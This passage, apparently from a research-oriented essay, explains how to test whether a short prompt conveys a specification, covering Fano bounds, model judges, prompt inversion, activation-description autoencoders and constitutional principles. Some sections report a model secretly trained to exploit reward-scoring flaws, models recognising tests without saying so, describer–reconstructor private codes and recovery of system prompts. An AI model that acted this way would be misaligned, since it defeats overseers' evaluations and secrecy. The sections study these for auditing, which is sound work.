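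The clinic's manager would make a similar mistake by using a text-similarity program to choose the draft closest to each prompt and then using the same program to match drafts to prompts. The selection alone could raise the matching score. Using human judges, or a program that wasn't used to choose the drafts, would avoid this.

### Turning accuracy into bits

An accuracy of 60% is much more impressive with 20 prompts than with two. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, puts such scores on a common scale. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, give it for K equally likely options. In bits, it is

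I(prompt; pick) ≥ log₂ K − h(ε) − ε log₂(K − 1)

where ε is the share of wrong picks and h(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε). With 20 prompts and 60% accuracy, ε is 0.4 and the bound is

4.32 − 0.97 − 1.70 = 1.65 bits

The 4.32 bits are the maximum for 20 prompts, as before. The 0.97 bits are the uncertainty about whether a pick is right. The 1.70 bits are the uncertainty about which of the other 19 prompts is right when the pick is wrong, which happens in 40% of cases. Since the judges see only the draft, it must contain at least 1.65 bits of information about which prompt produced it.

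The same figure comes from averaging the evidence in each pick. A correct pick has a likelihood ratio of 12, which gives 3.58 bits. A wrong pick happens 40% of the time when drafts are informative and 95% of the time when readers guess, so it gives −1.25 bits. The average is 0.6 × 3.58 − 0.4 × 1.25 = 1.65 bits.

The minimum number of bits depends heavily on the length of the list:

| Accuracy | 2 prompts | 20 prompts | 100 prompts |
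|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.03 | 1.65 | 3.02 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 3.43 | 5.51 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 4.32 | 6.64 |

These figures assume that the measured accuracy is exact. If judges matched 60 of 100 drafts correctly, the true accuracy could plausibly be from 50% to 69%, which gives between 1.2 and 2.1 bits.

The bound is exact only if judges are equally reliable whichever prompt they pick and spread their mistakes evenly over all the wrong prompts. Suppose the 20 clinics form ten similar pairs, and every wrong pick is the other clinic in the right pair. Accuracy is still 60%, but the picks carry 4.32 − 0.97 = 3.35 bits, because even a wrong pick identifies the pair. The manager should therefore record which prompt the judges picked each time, as well as whether it was right.

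According to *Estimating mutual information in high dimensions via classification error* (2016), the bound can be a vast underestimate. The cap of log₂ K also applies, so a prompt that contributed 50 bits would score at most 4.32 bits in a test with 20 prompts.

The inequality also limits how well any judge can do. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) gives a simpler form, in which the error rate is at least 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ K when I is in bits. If the picks carry only one bit of information about the prompt, accuracy can't exceed 46%. A judge who scores much higher must be getting information from somewhere else, such as the order of the files.

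The 1.65 bits measure how well judges can tell which of the 20 prompts produced the draft, but they don't show that the draft contains the clinic's protocol. Judges might recognise our clinic's drafts only by the calls to older patients, even though the quarry's medic is missing from them. To find out whether the judges relied on those calls, the manager can delete them from all the drafts and repeat the test with new judges.

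### When nobody can match them

If the judges score 5%, the prompts may still have influenced the drafts, because the test may be too small to detect the effect. If the true accuracy were 10%, a test with 100 drafts would reach the threshold of ten correct picks only about 55% of the time. The judges may also be careless or misunderstand the task. The manager can check for this by adding drafts from prompts that contain each clinic's whole protocol. If the judges can't match those drafts either, they aren't good enough for the test.

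A reader can also fail to use available information. Karim and colleagues gave small language models prompts that assigned a word to each of two labels, with long stretches of filler after each assignment, and then asked for the first word. The models often gave the wrong one. Yet when Qwen2.5-3B answered wrongly, a simple classifier could recover the right word from its internal activations 74% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing. Repeating the correct assignment near the question raised the model's score from 0 to 399 out of 400 in one test. The model therefore held much more information than its wrong answers suggested.

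Some traces of a prompt may be invisible to human readers but still affect another model. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave a "teacher" model a one-line instruction such as "My favorite color is emerald" and had it generate unrelated text, such as lists of numbers from 0 to 99. They then trained a "student" copy of the same model on this text, usually 10,000 examples, without the instruction. The student often became more likely to name the teacher's colour, or a related one, as its favourite. Zhao and Zhong say the patterns in such data are hard for people to discern.

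The data often conveyed the teacher's trait imprecisely. For example, the emerald teacher could make "green" gain more than "emerald". In 75.3% of the 900 combinations of teacher trait and experimental condition, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own trait. But in all 30 conditions, the gains were larger among related traits, such as similar colours. A judge asked to pick the exact trait could therefore fail often even though the data contained clear evidence of the colour family.

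These experiments used open models of about seven or eight billion parameters, and each student started as a copy of its teacher. The students also learned from thousands of examples, so a single list of numbers may carry very little information. The experiments show that transmission can occur even when people fail to match outputs to prompts. They don't support the manager's claim that the prompt conveyed instructions to a nurse, because a nurse can't get an instruction to lock the door from a pattern that no reader can detect.

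### Models as judges

Comparing 100 protocols with 20 prompts would take human judges many hours, so a manager might well use a language model. *Stories of Your Life as Others* (2026), which evaluates life stories that models write from personality profiles, used language models as "masked matchers". A forced choice suits a model judge better than an open question about quality, because a model that would rate every draft highly still has to choose one.

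A language model used as the judge can miss information that human readers would catch. In PersonaEval, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified the speaker 68.8% of the time and most models scored between 40% and 60%, while people scored 90.8%. If every question had four equally likely options, Fano's inequality implies that the best model recovered at least 0.6 bits of information about the speaker and people at least 1.4. Replacing human judges with that model could therefore miss more than half of what the text conveys.

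The gap probably exaggerates the models' weakness on ordinary dialogue. Zhou and colleagues removed every question on which another model, Qwen-max, put more than 50% confidence in the right answer, but they didn't screen out questions that were easy for people. The models also date from 2025, and current ones are probably better. Some already ranked the right speaker first or second almost every time. Models trained to reason did better than others, while extra training on role-play data didn't help and sometimes made models worse. Before relying on a model judge, the manager should test it on drafts that human judges have already matched.

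Kamitani and Shirakawa advise using a judge from a different model family, since models recognise and prefer their own writing. That preference matters less when all 100 drafts come from the same model, but more if the manager revises the prompt until the judge matches its drafts correctly. The judge then influences the drafts it scores, so a judge that wasn't used during revision should do the final test.

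### Recovering the prompt without a list

A harder test gives the reader no options at all and asks for the prompt itself. Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, trained a model to do this by running text backwards. They had the target model continue from every token in its vocabulary, reversed the resulting sequences, and trained a new model to predict each previous token. They then fine-tuned it on 400 real prompts with the target model's responses and tested it on 100 more. It works from a single response:

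| Method | Model that wrote the responses | Prompts recovered exactly | Similarity in meaning, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTP | Qwen3-0.6B chat | 64.8% | 86.1 |
| PTP | Llama 2 7B chat | 17% | 84 |
| Output-to-Prompt | Qwen3-0.6B chat | 25.4% | 89.4 |
| Reverse Prompt Engineering | Qwen3-0.6B chat | 0.6% | 65.3 |

The similarity score compares numerical representations of the two prompts. It barely changes between the first two rows, although exact recovery falls by almost three-quarters, and it is higher for Output-to-Prompt than for PTP. A method that almost never recovers the prompt still scores 65.3. A high score therefore means little unless the evaluator knows how similar two different prompts from the same collection usually are.

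The recovering model reproduced 64.8% of the prompts exactly, which shows that a response can reveal a great deal about its prompt. But the prompts were only about 25 to 30 tokens long, and the responses came from a very small model. The recovering model may also have learned what people in that collection tend to ask. When Suhail and colleagues fine-tuned it on prompts from a different collection, its score for overlapping word sequences fell from 63 to 26. Familiarity with the kind of prompt therefore probably contributed to the result, although changing the collection could also have affected how well the model learned the format.

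Access to more than one piece of text makes it easier to recover a prompt. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and Morris, 2025) used the target model's next-token probabilities over several steps instead of just its output words, which raised exact recovery from 17% to 60% in one case. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) recovers prompts from a model's text outputs and assumes the attacker also has full access to the underlying model. It distinguishes between user prompts, where the attacker sees one output, and system prompts, where repeated queries can produce several. The clinic's judges could likewise read all five drafts from a prompt together, which would help them distinguish the prompt's influence from chance. The resulting bits would describe the five drafts as a set rather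 than any single draft.

Different prompts can produce much the same output, so failing to recover the exact prompt doesn't show that its content was lost. Suhail and colleagues therefore also ran the recovered prompts through the target model and compared the new responses with the originals. A prompt-recovery model also needs its own null control, a draft generated from the frame-only prompt. If the model still returns "a rural clinic where one nurse works alone at night" from that draft, those words came from its training.

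## A worked case: descriptions of a model's internal activations

A model that tries to recover a prompt from an output can rely on its training when the output reveals little, and so can a model that describes another model's internal activations. As a language model reads a text, each of its layers, the successive stages of its computation, produces a list of numbers for every token. These lists, or vectors, are the activations. In the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, each vector has 3,584 numbers, and nobody can tell what they mean by looking at them. Several methods therefore pass vectors from one model, the target, to another, the describer, which describes them in ordinary English.

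The describer turns a few vectors into fluent prose, so some of that prose may come from its own training. Suppose the target has just read the clinic's 32-word prompt, and the describer writes "a safety procedure with a locked door". The target may already have been preparing to write about a locked door. But the describer may have recovered "alone" and "safe" from the activations and guessed the rest, or it may mention locked doors whenever it detects a night shift.

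### Reading the input instead of the model

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tests two such methods. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a prompt and lets the describer continue the text. The describer needs no special training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the describer to answer questions about activations. Earlier researchers had evaluated both methods on simple facts. For example, the target reads a text that mentions the United States, and the describer has to name the country's currency from the target's activations.

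Li and colleagues added a control that used no activations. They gave an ordinary copy of the same model the input text and the question. The scores are the share of correct answers, averaged over six kinds of fact:

| What answered the question | Llama 3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| LIT, from activations | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes, from activations | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Ordinary model, from the input text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

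A describer could therefore score well on this benchmark by recovering "United States" from the activations and supplying "dollar" from its own knowledge, even if the target model never computed anything about dollars.

This explanation works only if the activations preserve enough of the text. To check, Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct the input text from the activations. They then gave an ordinary Llama 3 the reconstructed text and the question, but no activations. It averaged 0.64, the same as LIT. With the activation of only one token, the reconstructions were worse and the average fell to about 0.3. Patchscopes, which also uses one token, scored 0.38, but it got one attempt per layer of the describer and was marked correct if any attempt was right. With a single attempt it scored about 0.1.

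These tests show that the benchmark can't distinguish recovering the text from reading the target's own knowledge, but they don't show that the describers worked by recovering the text.

### When the two models know different things

The target and the describer are often copies of the same model, so they know much the same facts. Li and colleagues separated their knowledge by writing biographies of invented people, with a country, a favourite food and four other attributes for each. They trained the target, the describer or both on these biographies, then asked the describer about the people. The average scores over the six attributes were:

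| Which model had learned the biographies | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Both | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Describer only | 0.27 | 0.37 |

The describer did equally well whether or not the target knew anything about these people, so its correct answers don't show that it read anything from the target's activations. Many were probably guesses, since each attribute in the last two rows had at most ten possible values.

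The zeros are harder to interpret. The invented answers were new to the describer, so it might have been unable to name them even if the activations pointed to them. A simple classifier trained on the target's activations was right only 18% to 38% of the time, so these facts may also have been hard to read from the activations.

In another version, the people had realistic names, but Li and colleagues shuffled their attributes before training the target. The original attributes fitted the stereotypes suggested by the names, and the describer's answers matched them better than they matched the shuffled ones the target had learned. The describer relied on what is usually true of people with such names.

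### Rebuilding the activation from its description

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method at Anthropic in May that seems to check itself. A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both adapted from the target. The describer receives one activation in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and tries to produce the original activation. Training rewards the describer for text that lets the reconstructor get close. The usual score is

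fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

A score of 1 means a perfect reconstruction, and 0 means one no better than always guessing the mean. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The describer wrote nonsense when both parts started as plain copies of the target. So Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a model reading the text would be thinking about, and first trained both parts on the resulting summaries. This alone brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. During later training, they penalised the describer for drifting too far from how it wrote after this first stage. The descriptions may therefore sound like accounts of a model's thoughts partly because Claude's summaries did.

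A high score means the description contains enough information to pick out the activation, but the description need not be true, as Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. A shelf mark lets a librarian fetch the right book without describing what is in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training objective doesn't require the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation.

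*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports two matching tests on a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. In each comparison, the reconstructor turned the descriptions into vectors, and the description whose vector was closer to the real activation won. The right description won all 320 comparisons against descriptions of other activations. Against copies of itself with one claim changed, it won only 60.2% of the time, with a 95% interval from 47% to 73%.

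One of these edits changed "trademark" to "copyright". The reconstructor was more sensitive to changes in wording than to changes in the facts. On average, changing a claim increased the angle between the reconstruction and the real activation by 0.06 degrees, while a light rewording that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, reversed 1,517 specific claims in descriptions from a Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder, one at a time. Reversing a claim made the reconstruction noticeably worse only about 2% of the time. This is a lower bound, because a related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the main test missed claims at the same rate, the true figure would still be below 10%. The reconstruction score survived paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so it seems to depend more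 on the general subject than on particular facts.

The describer and reconstructor could also develop a private code, in which false wording carries information that only this pair can use. Dingeto found such codes in all five standard training runs on artificial texts whose true content was known. The original reconstructor depended on 53% to 89% of the claims in the coded parts of the descriptions. A reconstructor with no earlier exposure to that describer's output depended on only 8% to 23% of those claims, although it still used the true claims.

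The released autoencoders don't seem to rely much on private codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the autoencoders' descriptions and translated them into French, and the reconstructions got only slightly worse. Denamganaï also found little damage when an outside model reworded the text. The more likely problem with them is that the describer is barely penalized for including a false detail in plain English.

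### Planting statements in the training summaries

In a robustness experiment, researchers altered the summaries used to start the training of a Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder. They first ended every summary with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The describer learned to repeat the sentence, but stopped within the first 100 of about 780 updates in the reconstruction stage. The researchers then had Claude add expressions of love for Carthage to the body of the summaries. After 200 updates, only 0.6% of descriptions mentioned the city. Descriptions have a length limit, so remarks that don't vary with the activation take up space that could hold information useful to the reconstructor.

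False statements about the text itself were much harder to remove. The researchers asked Claude to write summaries that were related to each text but false, and trained a second autoencoder on them. Another model then judged how many of the describers' claims were true of the text, with partial credit:

| Starting summaries | Variance explained after training | True claims before reconstruction training | True claims after it |
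|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The autoencoder with false summaries reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal one, even though more than 99% of its claims were false. Training for reconstruction also made the normal describer less truthful.

This may be partly because Claude usually quoted the text's last words correctly even when asked for falsehoods. With only the final paragraph of each summary, which covers those last words, the variance explained was still 0.67. The experiment used a small, old model trained on relatively few documents, so the percentages may not carry over to the Claude autoencoders.

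### Informative descriptions with invented details

Researchers call these fluent but false details confabulations. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked the claims of four autoencoders released by Anthropic against the source texts and found that between 76% and 93% were unsupported or contradicted. Some of these claims may be predictions about what comes next, which the text so far can't support, but many are plainly wrong. For example, one source text gave a performer's real surname as Grizzell, but the description gave it variously as Ellis, Gellell and Ellzell. Two of these resemble the real surname, which may be how a false name helps the reconstructor.

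This high error rate is a problem for Denamganaï's second test, which relies on the original description being true. If the claim about trademarks was already false, changing it to copyright only replaced one error with another, and we shouldn't expect the reconstructor to favour the original. The 60.2% may therefore understate how well it distinguishes true claims from false ones.

Yet the descriptions were informative. A judge that saw only the description picked the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. Lek and colleagues also swapped the description for one of a very similar text with a different answer, such as "Bob lent Alice a book" instead of "Alice lent Bob a book". Early in the reconstruction training, the right description's advantage over the swapped one rose from between 0.9 and 1.6 bits to between 1.7 and 3.5 bits. At 3.5 bits, the right description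 made the correct answer about 11 times as probable as the swapped one did.

When Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders for three open models, unsupported claims and writing errors increased as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a substantial but roughly constant rate of false claims in the Claude autoencoders. They also found that claims were more often true when they described the general theme rather than specifics, or when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. They advise reading the descriptions for themes.

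Lek and colleagues propose a partial remedy called Flow-NLA. Its reconstructor models the whole range of activations that would fit a description, instead of predicting a single one. This kept much of the gain in useful information and slowed the growth of unsupported claims.

When a describer answers a question about an activation incorrectly, nobody can tell whether it failed to read the activation or misused what it read. To address this, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, first reconstruct the source text without using the question, then have a separate model answer from that reconstruction alone. With activations from Llama 3.1 8B, their method scored 0.62, compared with 0.49 for the best earlier method, and it made up patients' names far less often when tested on clinical summaries. However, 37% of the reconstructions were highly repetitive. The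 method is also poorly suited to finding anything the target model has added, because it is designed to recover the input.

### One text, three secret words

The best evidence that describers can convey more than the input comes from Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. They used three fine-tuned copies of each of four open models. Each copy was trained to hint at a different secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. All three copies of a model got the same prompts, none of which contained the secret words. The researchers then ran each original model's released describer, which had never been trained on any of the copies.

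These are the shares of token positions in the identical text at which the description named a secret word:

| Target model | Its own secret word | Either of the other two words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.2% | 2.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.5% | 0.3% |

At one token of a prompt asking for the secret word, the description of the "moon" version's activations mentioned trivia about the moon, while the description of the "ship" version's activations mentioned word associations for "ship". The input and the describer were the same in both cases, so neither recovering the input nor the describer's own knowledge can explain the difference. Only the target's weights differed, so the information about the word must have reached the describer through the activations.

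This doesn't contradict Li and colleagues' results. Their text-only control showed that the benchmark doesn't require any information beyond the input, and their biographies showed that a describer may answer from its own knowledge when the target has none. Torrielli and colleagues kept the text and the describer fixed and changed only the target, which showed that information from the target can also reach the description. It probably also helped that the describer already knew the word "moon", unlike the invented facts in the biographies.

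The test covers only three words, and training a model to conceal one word may leave an unusually strong trace. Most descriptions didn't name the word, so an auditor who didn't know it would have to pick it out from many other details. The comparison also can't show whether any particular sentence in a description is true. An auditor has to check claims about the input against the source text, as Lek and colleagues did.

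### Claims about what the target believes

Claims about the target's plans or beliefs can't be checked against a source text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested some of them by intervening in the target. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme, the description mentioned "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", changed related words too, and had the reconstructor turn the original and edited descriptions into vectors. Adding the difference between the vectors to the model's activation made the model rhyme with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

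In another test, the system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applying the difference in the same way made the model choose odd numbers more often. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about its situation. Šekrst and Geld reply that the added vector may just work like an extra instruction. They think the experiment shows that the state influences the choice, but not that it is a belief.

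The same disagreement applies to the safety claim that models sometimes recognise a test without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description mentioned being tested. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its own output. They also flagged two of 50 transcripts of real coding work. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic reduced the share of transcripts flagged or left it unchanged in all 11 evaluations where they tried it.

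Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing artificial wording or exam formatting would respond in the same way. A better control would separate format from purpose by comparing real requests written like exam questions with tests written like ordinary requests.

In an auditing experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a model secretly trained to exploit supposed flaws in how AI developers score answers. The model had learned about these flaws from documents describing a fictional Oxford study. The descriptions of its activations sometimes named the study, although the autoencoder's own training data never mentioned it. But the describer had started as a copy of that model, so it already had some knowledge of the study in its weights, and the name could have come from there. Starting the describer from a model that had never seen those documents would show whether the name came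 from the target's activations.

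## Judging claims that a short prompt conveyed a specification

A chat model, like the describer that named the Oxford study, may already contain what its input seems to have supplied. This matters when someone types a sentence or two and reports that the model took on a whole set of requirements, values or character traits. A convincing output is usually the evidence for such a claim of specification transfer, but it could support any of three claims.

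| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The output is good | A check of the output itself, such as a clinician's review | Errors or omissions |
| The prompt selected a specification the model already held | The output contains far more than the prompt states, and other prompts bring out other specifications | The same content appears whatever the prompt |
| The prompt conveyed a specification the model lacked | Counter-default clauses are rare with a null prompt, common with the real one, and change when the prompt's content changes | The clauses are missing, or just as common with the null prompt |

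An output can be good even if the prompt's details contributed nothing to it. The prompt can still contribute by selecting which output the model produces, and that is often all the user needs. Six tokens were enough to select the first Harry Potter novel, although they contain almost none of its text.

A prompt needs more information to convey a specification than to select one the model already knows. Suppose a model knows 1,000 kinds of document and is equally likely to write any of them. Naming one takes about 10 bits, however long the document is. If the document must also include a clinic's four house rules, and each rule could plausibly have been any of eight alternatives, there are 4,096 possible combinations. Identifying the clinic's combination takes another 12 bits, which the name of the document doesn't provide.

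A model can lack a specification even if it has learned every idea in it. Any current model can describe a locked door and a volunteer driver, but it has no information that this clinic uses both, so a new combination of familiar rules still has to come from the prompt.

### The verdict on the triage protocol

The clinic's drafts were probably good. They contained an average of 7.4 of the eight standard clauses. But the count only measures whether the clauses are present, so a clinician would still have to check that the instructions are safe.

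The prompt also selected a specification the model already had. The bare request for a telephone triage protocol produced 7.3 of the same eight clauses, so the words "telephone triage protocol" accounted for nearly all of that selection.

The claim that the prompt conveyed the clinic's own protocol mostly fails. The original 16-word prompt mentions none of the four house rules, and the 32-word version raised the average number of rules in the outputs only from 0.2 to 1.6.

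Even 1.6 is generous for what the prompt conveyed. The sentence about keeping the nurse safe made the locked door common, but a clinic that leaves its door open and employs a guard could have written the same sentence. The prompt conveyed a concern for the nurse's safety, and the model supplied a usual way to address it. The manager can fairly say that the prompt produced a usable standard protocol and hinted at three of the clinic's four rules.

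### "Do what's best for humanity"

It is harder to judge whether a short prompt conveyed values than whether it conveyed house rules, because models' training data already contains so much about values. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) asked whether a principle roughly like "do what's best for humanity" could replace a list of rules against particular faults. The Anthropic researchers used the company's training method, constitutional AI. One model writes two answers to each question, and a second, the feedback model, picks the better one according to a written principle. The researchers use these choices to train a preference model to score answers, then train an assistant to give answers that score well.

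"Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI" started with 20 principles, four for each of five faults: a stated desire for power, for self-preservation, or for self-replication, a taste for risk, and insistence on having an identity. It then replaced them with nine principles about the good of humanity, and the feedback model used one of these at random for each comparison. Some of the nine came close to naming the original faults, for example by contrasting the good of humanity with the AI's own interests.

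The cleanest comparison changed only the principles and kept the same questions and pairs of answers. On some of the nine tests, the preference model trained with the general principles did nearly as well as the one trained with the targeted principles. The general-principles model did worst on the test for insistence on identity, where it preferred the harmless answer nearly 60% of the time.

Another preference model, trained on a more varied set of 97,706 questions, recognised harmful answers better than one trained on human feedback. Kundu and colleagues also trained an assistant using the general principles and human judgements of helpfulness. Crowdworkers found it nearly as harmless as an assistant trained with principles aimed at harmful content, and it expressed much less desire for power or survival.

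This is good evidence that general principles can do much of the work of specific ones. It doesn't show how much the wording contributed, because there was no version in which the feedback model chose without a principle. The feedback model also received worked examples of the task, which may have shown what kind of answer counts as better. The varied questions came from a list of faults that another model had extended from the original five, so the researchers' concerns also reached the training data through the questions. Four further runs would help:

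| Change to the feedback model's prompt | What the result would show |
|---|---|
| Ask only "Which response is better?" | Which answers it prefers by default |
| Also remove the worked examples | How much the examples contributed |
| Ask which response is best for the AI | Whether changing whose good counts changes the choices |
| Ask which response is worst for humanity | Whether the wording can reverse the default |

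Nine short principles can have a large effect because the feedback model applies them so many times. Even if each of its 97,706 choices carries only a fraction of a bit, together they can convey far more information than the principles contain. The additional information comes from the questions, the answers and whatever the feedback model learned in training.

Kundu and colleagues found that the general principles seemed to work only with preference models of 175 billion parameters. They varied only the size of the preference model, and a 175-billion-parameter feedback model interpreted the principles in every case, so the result doesn't show that smaller models lacked a concept of humanity's good. Results with the targeted principles also showed a similar jump.

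The trained assistants also did things that the principles don't mention. When asked whether a country should welcome immigrants, they declined to give an opinion. Kundu and colleagues call it a potentially huge problem that the method leaves AI systems to interpret what is good for humanity, presumably from their training data. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that this could favour perspectives common in that data, in ways that are hard to detect before people use the system.

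### One sentence or 300,000 characters

Later researchers put constitutions directly into prompts, which makes them much easier to vary. Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025), in *SciFi-Benchmark*, tested 182 of them on decisions faced by robots and AIs in science fiction. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro whether each possible action violated the constitution and compared its answers with human judgements of 189 actions on which all raters agreed. They then repeated the test after telling the model to swap its understanding of good and bad:

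| Constitution | Characters | Agreement with people | Agreement after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 79.4% | 23.3% |
| "Do what is best for humanity" | 30 | 91.0% | 44.4% |
| Four random rules generated from science fiction | 335 | 90.5% | 43.9% |
| Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics | 370 | 91.0% | 70.9% |
| Nine statements about humanity's good | 559 | 91.0% | 76.7% |
| 128 rules with ten rounds of amendments | 309,457 | 91.5% | 92.3% |

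The gain from 79.4% to 91.0% doesn't cleanly measure what the six-word sentence added. Without a constitution, the researchers couldn't ask about violations, so they asked the vaguer question of whether each action was desirable. A better baseline would keep the question about violations and use an irrelevant constitution, such as the rules of chess.

In the normal condition, the five constitutions in the table perform almost the same. One percentage point is about two of the 189 actions, so 300,000 extra characters made no detectable difference. Sermanet and colleagues note that the model already largely agreed with the raters.

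The swap changes what "best" means to the model, and agreement under the six-word sentence falls below the 51% expected from guessing. The sentence selected the model's own idea of what is good, so it offered little protection when another instruction reversed that idea. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that specific rules hold up better because the model can apply them without deciding what is good. For example, a robot told that good is bad can still follow a rule against leaving a fenced area.

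Length alone doesn't explain the difference. The Three Laws are only 35 characters longer than the four random rules but score 27 points higher after the swap. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) lists all nine statements, which are adapted from Kundu and colleagues' principles. The statements mostly elaborate on the six-word sentence and raise agreement after the swap by 32 points, perhaps because several explicitly forbid harm, threats and risks to humanity. The 92.3% is less certain than it looks because it is among the best results from 182 constitutions on a small test.

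A shortened list of principles can also work as well as the full one. *C3AI* (2025) selected 15 of 58 principles published by Anthropic, and training on the 15 worked about as well as training on all 58. The other 43 may have been redundant, or perhaps neither list changed the model much. A comparison like this therefore also needs a model trained without any principles.

### Values the model already favours

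Models already express some values so strongly that a prompt can hardly increase them. In *MedConstBench*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that studied unstated requirements, gave ten open models 400 clinical dilemmas and 400 questions from an existing medical-ethics benchmark. The models answered with no constitution or with one of three: the American Medical Association's (AMA) principles, guidance on health AI from the World Health Organization (WHO), or a short prompt based on "first, do no harm". The other nine models scored each answer from 0 to 2 on each of four values: respect for patients' choices (autonomy), avoidance of harm, promotion of welfare and fairness.

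Nine of the ten models responded to the texts in broadly similar ways. Their average scores on the clinical dilemmas were:

| Principle | No constitution | AMA | WHO | "Do no harm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1.65 | 1.73 | 1.79 | 1.61 |
| Avoiding harm | 1.78 | 1.80 | 1.82 | 1.81 |
| Promoting welfare | 1.90 | 1.93 | 1.92 | 1.90 |
| Fairness | 1.37 | 1.43 | 1.58 | 1.35 |

Without the AMA's principles, the models already scored 1.90 on promoting welfare, so close to the maximum that no text could raise the score much. Someone who tested only the AMA's principles and looked only at welfare would find a score of 1.93 and might credit the text with it.

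The three texts also serve as swap controls for one another. The WHO guidance, which stresses autonomy and fair access to care, raised fairness by about 0.2 points, while the AMA's principles raised it by less than 0.1. The effect therefore depended on which medical text the prompt contained.

The models may still have learned the WHO's guidance in training. To find out, an evaluator could compare the full text with an instruction that only names the guidance, such as "Follow the WHO's guidance on AI for health." If both raise fairness equally, the name was enough for the models to retrieve what they had learned. If only the full text works, it supplied details the models hadn't learned or couldn't retrieve from the name.

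Llama 3 8B was the exception. The WHO text lowered its overall score on the dilemmas from 1.57 to 1.25 but raised it slightly on the other questions, from 1.70 to 1.72. A result from one model and one set of questions is therefore a poor guide to a constitution's effect on other models or questions.

Abbo and Belpaeme (2025), in *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, propose a way to measure a prompt's effect on values while accounting for values that were already present in a conversation. For each value, they count the conversations in which the model's reply adds the value (a gain), keeps it, loses it, or leaves it absent. The score is

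score = gains + kept − losses − ½ × absent

which they rescale to run from 0 to 1. They tested it on 1,000 dialogues with Wizard-Vicuna-13B-Uncensored, an open model without the usual safety training. The baseline prompt asked for a short response. The other prompt asked for a short response that aligned with a named value, and they ran it for each of ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. The average score rose from 0.57 to 0.83. Adding the gains to the values kept gives the share of conversations in which a value was present after the reply:

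| Value | Baseline prompt | Prompt naming the value |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism | 78.9% | 92.5% |
| Self-direction | 36.7% | 84.2% |
| Conformity | 41.2% | 51.4% |
| Average of all ten | 54.6% | 81.8% |

Most of universalism's 92.5% appeared without the prompt, and the prompt increased self-direction far more than universalism. Without the baseline, universalism would look tied for the prompt's greatest success.

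Part of the increase may come from the automatic classifier that detected the values. It scored only 0.66 out of 1 when Abbo and Belpaeme checked it against labelled text. Its input included the preceding turn of the dialogue as well as the reply, so it could detect a value that the reply didn't express. It might also classify a reply as traditional just because the reply repeats the word "tradition". The experiment also has no swap control. If the prompt for security raised self-direction as well, part of the effect would come from mentioning any value at all.

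The prompt gives only the name of each value, so the model must already have learned something about what self-direction involves. The experiment is good evidence that a prompt can select a value the model has already learned, but it didn't test whether a prompt can convey an unfamiliar one.

### Selecting values and describing them

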